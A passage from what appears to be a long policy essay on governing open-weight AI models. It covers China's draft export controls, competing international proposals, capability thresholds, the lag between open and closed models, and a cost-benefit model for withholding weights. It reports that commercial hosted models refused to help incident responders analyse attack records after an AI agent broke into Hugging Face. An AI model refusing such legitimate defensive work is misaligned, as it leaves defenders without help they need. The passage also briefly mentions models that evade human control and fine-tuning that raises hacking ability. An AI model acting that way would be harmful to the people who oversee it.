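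| Registration before export | In force since 16 October | Exporters must report transfers of the listed technologies |
| General AI law | Planned, no official draft | Unknown |

### Easier to publish than to sell

The export catalogue that the ministry wants to extend is already law. Companies may not export the technologies it prohibits and need a licence for those it restricts. For other technologies, they only have to register the contract, as the commerce ministry explained in 2025.

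On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) proposed 40 additions to China's export controls, 23 of them for AI. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion weights, but that developers who publish such models in future would get automatic licences. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over the limit but would be exempt because it is already public.

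China's draft rules are stricter about giving a model's weights to one known customer than about publishing them for everyone. Suppose Moonshot finishes a model with 3 trillion weights and a bank in São Paulo wants to use it. Moonshot needs no licence if the bank uses the model through its API. To publish the weights, Moonshot needs only an automatic licence, which a ministry spokesperson said would let companies export more or less as soon as they file. To install a private copy in the bank's own data centre, it needs an ordinary licence. Haydn Belfield's proposal for an international agency takes the opposite approach. Under it, weights would go to known licence-holders because inspectors can check them.

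The draft makes more sense as industrial policy, since it would stop a foreign rival from quietly buying advanced technology while protecting the open-source releases that bring Chinese companies users and outside improvements. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that exempting APIs and apps could also let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad.

The draft's top tier gives other countries only limited protection. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited items include the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. These rules mostly protect Chinese secrets, but the ban on exporting AI that generates and mutates malicious code would also make people abroad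 safer.

A model's size is easy to check but a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Mid-tier open models were good enough for some of the attacks of autumn 2026, while few criminals can run a model of 2 trillion weights on their own machines. A developer could also stay below the threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion. Chen's middle tier would require a security assessment before publication, whereas the automatic licence seems closer to a notification. The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after the duty to register exports had taken effect.

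The ministry promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for training, sharing technology and making rules together. So far membership has had little to do with access to models, because China's companies publish them for everyone. If China began to hold back its best models or the technology behind them, membership could become more valuable, because China could offer members easier export licences and ration access among them.

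### Three proposals from outside China

Anthropic set out its position in late July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes such a ban. Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", much as China describes its own models, but it wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risks arise when a model acts against its developer's intentions.) Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

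Amodei disagrees with the claim in the technology companies' open letter that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wants tests to determine whether openness makes a particular model more dangerous. This is reasonable, though Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit if tests kept open rivals off the market.

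Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. It also wants to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Amodei thinks limited cooperation is still possible because biological attacks threaten China too. That shared threat may be enough to secure cooperation on biological risks. A limit on publishing strong coding models would hurt Chinese companies more, since such models attract users, and Anthropic does not propose offering them anything in return.

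The multi-tier paper by Toh and Jain, whose account of what a developer loses by publishing came up in the nuclear case, proposes different tiers from Chen's. The lowest is for learning and has open weights. The middle one is for research and development, with stricter checks on users as models become more capable. Frontier models make up the top tier, and nobody could download them. A regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest score decides the tier:

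*T* = max(*T*capability, *T*autonomy, *T*field, *T*use).

This rule is cautious but can be too blunt for recipient states. Suppose an energy ministry wants to download an assistant for running its power grid, built on a modest model that scores 1 for capability. Because critical infrastructure scores 3, the assistant would be in the top tier, and the ministry could not download it. Autonomy is also hard to score from the weights alone, because a framework like ARTEX can turn a model that only answers questions into one that carries out an attack over several hours.

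Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open weights are a good place for the United States and China to start cooperating. Researchers in either country can download and test the other's open models, so neither side has to take the other's word. Both governments also want open models to flourish and would suffer from a public backlash if one caused a disaster. An American government centre has already examined DeepSeek's models, and a Chinese think tank with government ties has evaluated 15 open coding models. Loke and Casper would start with a technical working group and work on shared standards later. AsiaOne reported that by September 2026 the two countries had set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

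Until its weights are published, an open-weight model is as secret as a closed one, so the advantage that Loke and Casper describe comes too late to stop a dangerous release. Their working group would also include only the two leading powers, although many people who use the models or are harmed by their misuse live elsewhere.

### How a tiered bargain would work

The three proposals could fit together. Developers would submit models for testing and publish those below the threshold. States that accepted safety commitments would get supervised access to the models above it.

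Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other an unreleased model to test. Toh and Jain recommend independent evaluators and an international body that publishes the criteria. Each country's institute could then apply those criteria to its own companies. Once a model was public, anyone could repeat the tests, and a government that had passed a dangerous model would risk exposure. The inspection that Loke and Casper discuss would therefore give the testers a reason to be honest, although it could not undo a mistake.

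The threshold for open release should depend on abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems, or set up copies of the model that run without human control. Toh and Jain would use training compute only as a rough first check, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. Setting the threshold, like filtering training data, is probably easier in biology than in cybersecurity, where a low threshold would hold back many useful programming tools and a high one would allow models that help criminals.

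Testers also have to consider what a model could do after someone fine-tunes it. Suppose the threshold is 50 points on a test of hacking ability and a new model scores 35. If skilled testers can raise the score only to 45 by fine-tuning the model, the developer may release the weights. If they can raise it to 55, the model counts as above the threshold. Toh and Jain similarly ask whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate fine-tuning, and would put the model in the next tier up until its developer showed that they did.

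This kind of margin cannot cover every later discovery. If a better fine-tuning method appears a year after publication and raises the model's score from 45 to 55, the agency can only warn defenders and allow less room for fine-tuning when it tests the next model.

A threshold is also easier to raise than to lower, because lowering it affects only future releases. A cautious agency would therefore start with a low threshold. It might raise it after defenders had fixed the relevant weaknesses, or after a model about as capable as those being withheld had become public, since withholding the others would then delay few attackers. But the second reason would let a developer outside the agreement raise the threshold for everyone by publishing such a model.

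For models above the threshold, recipients could get hosted access, a supervised copy for a national agency, or help repairing their systems. Hosted access can fail cyber-defenders, as it did after an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. Commey recounts that commercial hosted models refused to analyse the attack records because they contained real attack commands. The response team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. Commey suggests that providers create an emergency mode for identified responders, or that operators of critical infrastructure keep a vetted copy of a model ready. A bargain could promise either option to member states' cyber agencies.

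### What six months of exclusive access is worth

Suppose in January 2027 an American company finishes a closed model that crosses the threshold for hacking ability, and a Chinese company would publish an equally capable one in July. The American government offers hosted access to states that accept safety commitments for two years. One state's cyber agency values this access at 1 unit a month more than the best open model, and puts the total burden of the commitments at 9 units.

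If the Chinese company publishes in July, the agency gains 6 units from joining, which is less than 9, so it declines. If the company withholds its model for the full two years, the agency gains 24 units and joins. The agency breaks even at nine months of exclusive access. Negotiations also shorten this period. If the agreement isn't signed until March, the agency gets only four months of exclusive access before the July release.

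The American offer therefore depends on China holding back open releases. China would give up the users and goodwill that such releases bring, and could reasonably ask for something in return, such as chips, which Anthropic's policy rules out. A supplier can keep offering newer closed models, but each would give members only the same short lead.

Current estimates of the lag are all below nine months, though they measure different things:

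| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cybersecurity ability of leading open and closed models | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity ability of open and closed models | 6–7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight model and the best public closed ones | About 3 months |

Commey reports the institute's figure and notes that the institute's earlier evaluations, from January to September 2025, found a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group, published its estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The same method put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

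Subject matter probably explains part of the difference between the estimates. K3.1 Pro may be three months behind in general but further behind in hacking, because its training data was filtered. Timing also matters, because the gap narrows whenever a strong open model appears and widens until the next one. Raschka measured it a month after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. Negotiators discussing access to hacking ability should use the cybersecurity figures, while a health ministry would care more about Raschka's. None of the estimates counts closed models that companies have not released, so the real gap to the frontier is larger.

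*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses another figure, a lead of about seven months for American models over Chinese ones. This lead is measured between countries, so it would not shrink if an American company released the weights of its best model.

The lag in ability can also understate how useful an open model is to an attacker. The UK institute estimated that, at advertised prices, one long practice attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could try about 71 times with DeepSeek's model for the price of one attempt with Claude, which may make up for some of the difference in skill.

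### When withholding a model helps

A lag between models is also not the same as the time an attacker has to wait, because some attackers steal weights or buy illicit access and others never manage to run a published model. Commey's July 2026 paper, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, tries to take such differences into account. Its formula for how much a release adds to each group's ability appeared at the start, in the comparison of the two claims. The full model asks which of four policies does the most good overall:

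- controlled access through the developer's servers
- early access for selected defenders, followed by publication
- immediate publication with safeguards
- immediate publication with almost no safeguards.

For each policy, the model adds up benefits *b* minus harm *H* over time, counting later years for less at a discount rate ρ, and then subtracts a one-time loss *I* because nobody can recall published weights:

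*W* = ∫ e^(−ρt) (*b* − *H*) dt − *I*.

Harm rises when sophisticated attackers have the model and falls when defenders do. A large advantage for attackers does disproportionately more harm than a small one. Opportunists who misuse the model also add to the harm. Safeguards on a published model deter some of them but slow honest users a little.

The model makes other strong assumptions besides constant rates. It assumes that each group finds a substitute independently, so a single leak cannot supply everyone at once. It also assumes that a substitute is either good enough or useless, and that the developer keeps to its announced plan.

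With Commey's illustrative baseline values, giving defenders early access before publication scores highest (−1.067), narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards (−1.112). Controlled access scores −1.459, and publication with almost no safeguards scores −1.955. The best waiting period is 1.72 years, but the model allows at most two years, so this figure is not a recommendation.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8 per cent. These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right, and they change with the range of values tested. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3 per cent with a wider range and fell to 7.7 per cent with a narrower one. The model is more useful for showing what a government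 needs to find out than for choosing a policy.

Early access is close to what a tiered bargain would offer. If selected defenders put protection in place at a rate μ, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and publication follows after τ years, the chance that a defender is ready before both is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95 a year, a six-month head start gives a defender a 60 per cent chance. A ministry with two technicians might manage a rate of only 0.5 instead of 2.5, which would reduce its chance to 18 per cent. Even an unlimited delay would raise that to only 34 per cent, so staff who can install repairs would help such a ministry more than a later publication date.

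A simplified version of the model gives a tipping point between controlled access and publication. Suppose sophisticated attackers with the model would do 10 units of harm a year, and publication would bring 4 units of other benefits after subtracting all other costs. If the attackers had no other way to get such a model, publication would cost 6 units a year, or 0.6 of the harm they could do. Publication becomes the better choice when their rate of finding a substitute exceeds

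ρ × 0.6 / (1 − 0.6).

At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the tipping point is 0.525 a year, or an average wait of 1.9 years. If attackers would find a substitute sooner than that on average, publication is better. At a discount rate of 0.05, the tipping point is an average wait of about 13 years, so publication would be better even against quite slow attackers. This is because attackers get the model eventually, and a patient government gives more weight to the long period afterwards. Commey kept the discount rate fixed in the 2,048 trials, so the trials do not show how much it matters.

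The paper also implies that a tiered scheme needs more than an ability threshold, because two equally dangerous models may call for different treatment if attackers already have a substitute for one of them or if defenders can use one sooner. In the paper's baseline case, immediate publication with safeguards is better than early access only when defenders can turn the weights into working protection faster than sophisticated attackers can turn them into attacks. Many recipient states could not do that with a model as large as Kimi K3.

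### Whether the threshold becomes a permanent ceiling

Recipient states have good reason to worry about a threshold set by countries whose models already exceed it. Suppose an agreement fixes the threshold at the level of the best closed model of January 2027, and closed models keep improving. By January 2029, the best model that anyone may release openly would be 24 months behind the frontier, whereas without the agreement the gap might have stayed between three and seven months. The leading companies would also face less competition from open models, which would give them a commercial reason to keep finding dangers that justify the threshold.

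Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier models concentrates ability in fewer hands, and that supervised access for outside researchers reduces this problem without eliminating it. Finke warns that those who benefit from limits may spend heavily to keep them after they are no longer necessary. China's draft has a similar drawback for recipients, because the ministry promises to remove technology from its catalogue once it is no longer advanced, which would let others have it only after China had moved on to newer technology.

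The history of the nuclear treaty supports the objection. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons lost the chance to make a later renewal depend on disarmament by the five recognized nuclear powers, which still have their weapons.

A threshold based on specific dangerous abilities would do less harm than one based on general capability. A ministry that wants to answer questions about pregnancy does not need a model that can break into computers. Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro suggests that a developer can reduce one dangerous ability while preserving general performance, since the model still led other open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index in December. If developers could do this reliably, recipients might get nearly everything they wanted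 from models below the threshold, though they would still lose out in programming, where useful and dangerous skills overlap most.

Recipient states could also help run the tests. Their experts could check whether a model becomes more dangerous in Swahili or Khmer, and whether a small ministry could cope with the attacks it makes possible. They would then have their own evidence when a leading state claimed a model was too dangerous to publish. A seat without a vote would achieve much less. Few recipient states have enough specialists to fill a seat, so the leading states would probably have to pay for training specialists and for computing time.

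An expiry date would put the burden of proof on those who want to keep a limit. For example, a limit could lapse after two years unless most recipient states voted to renew it. Finke, who discusses limits on training rather than publication, favours a fixed period in which a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing them. A date is easy to verify, but developers may prepare models for release the moment it passes, whether or not the danger has fallen. Lifting a limit too early is worse for publication than for training, because a government can reimpose a training limit but cannot recall weights. A safer version would require the agency to retest each withheld model before the date and publish its reasons for holding any back.

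States could also insist on a right to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest builders have put up a large data centre in about that time. An unhappy member could then leave before an outsider caught up. But a recipient state with no frontier developer gains little from leaving, since it has no withheld model to publish.

Hosted access to models above the threshold is the quickest way to narrow the gap, because a state could use the best models while the limit on publication remained. But the state would not control those models, and the shutdown of June 2026 showed how suddenly such access can end. An agreement could suspend the publication limit if suppliers cut off members without good cause. This would give suppliers a reason to maintain access, but recipients might hesitate to lift the limit, because the newly published models could be used against them too.
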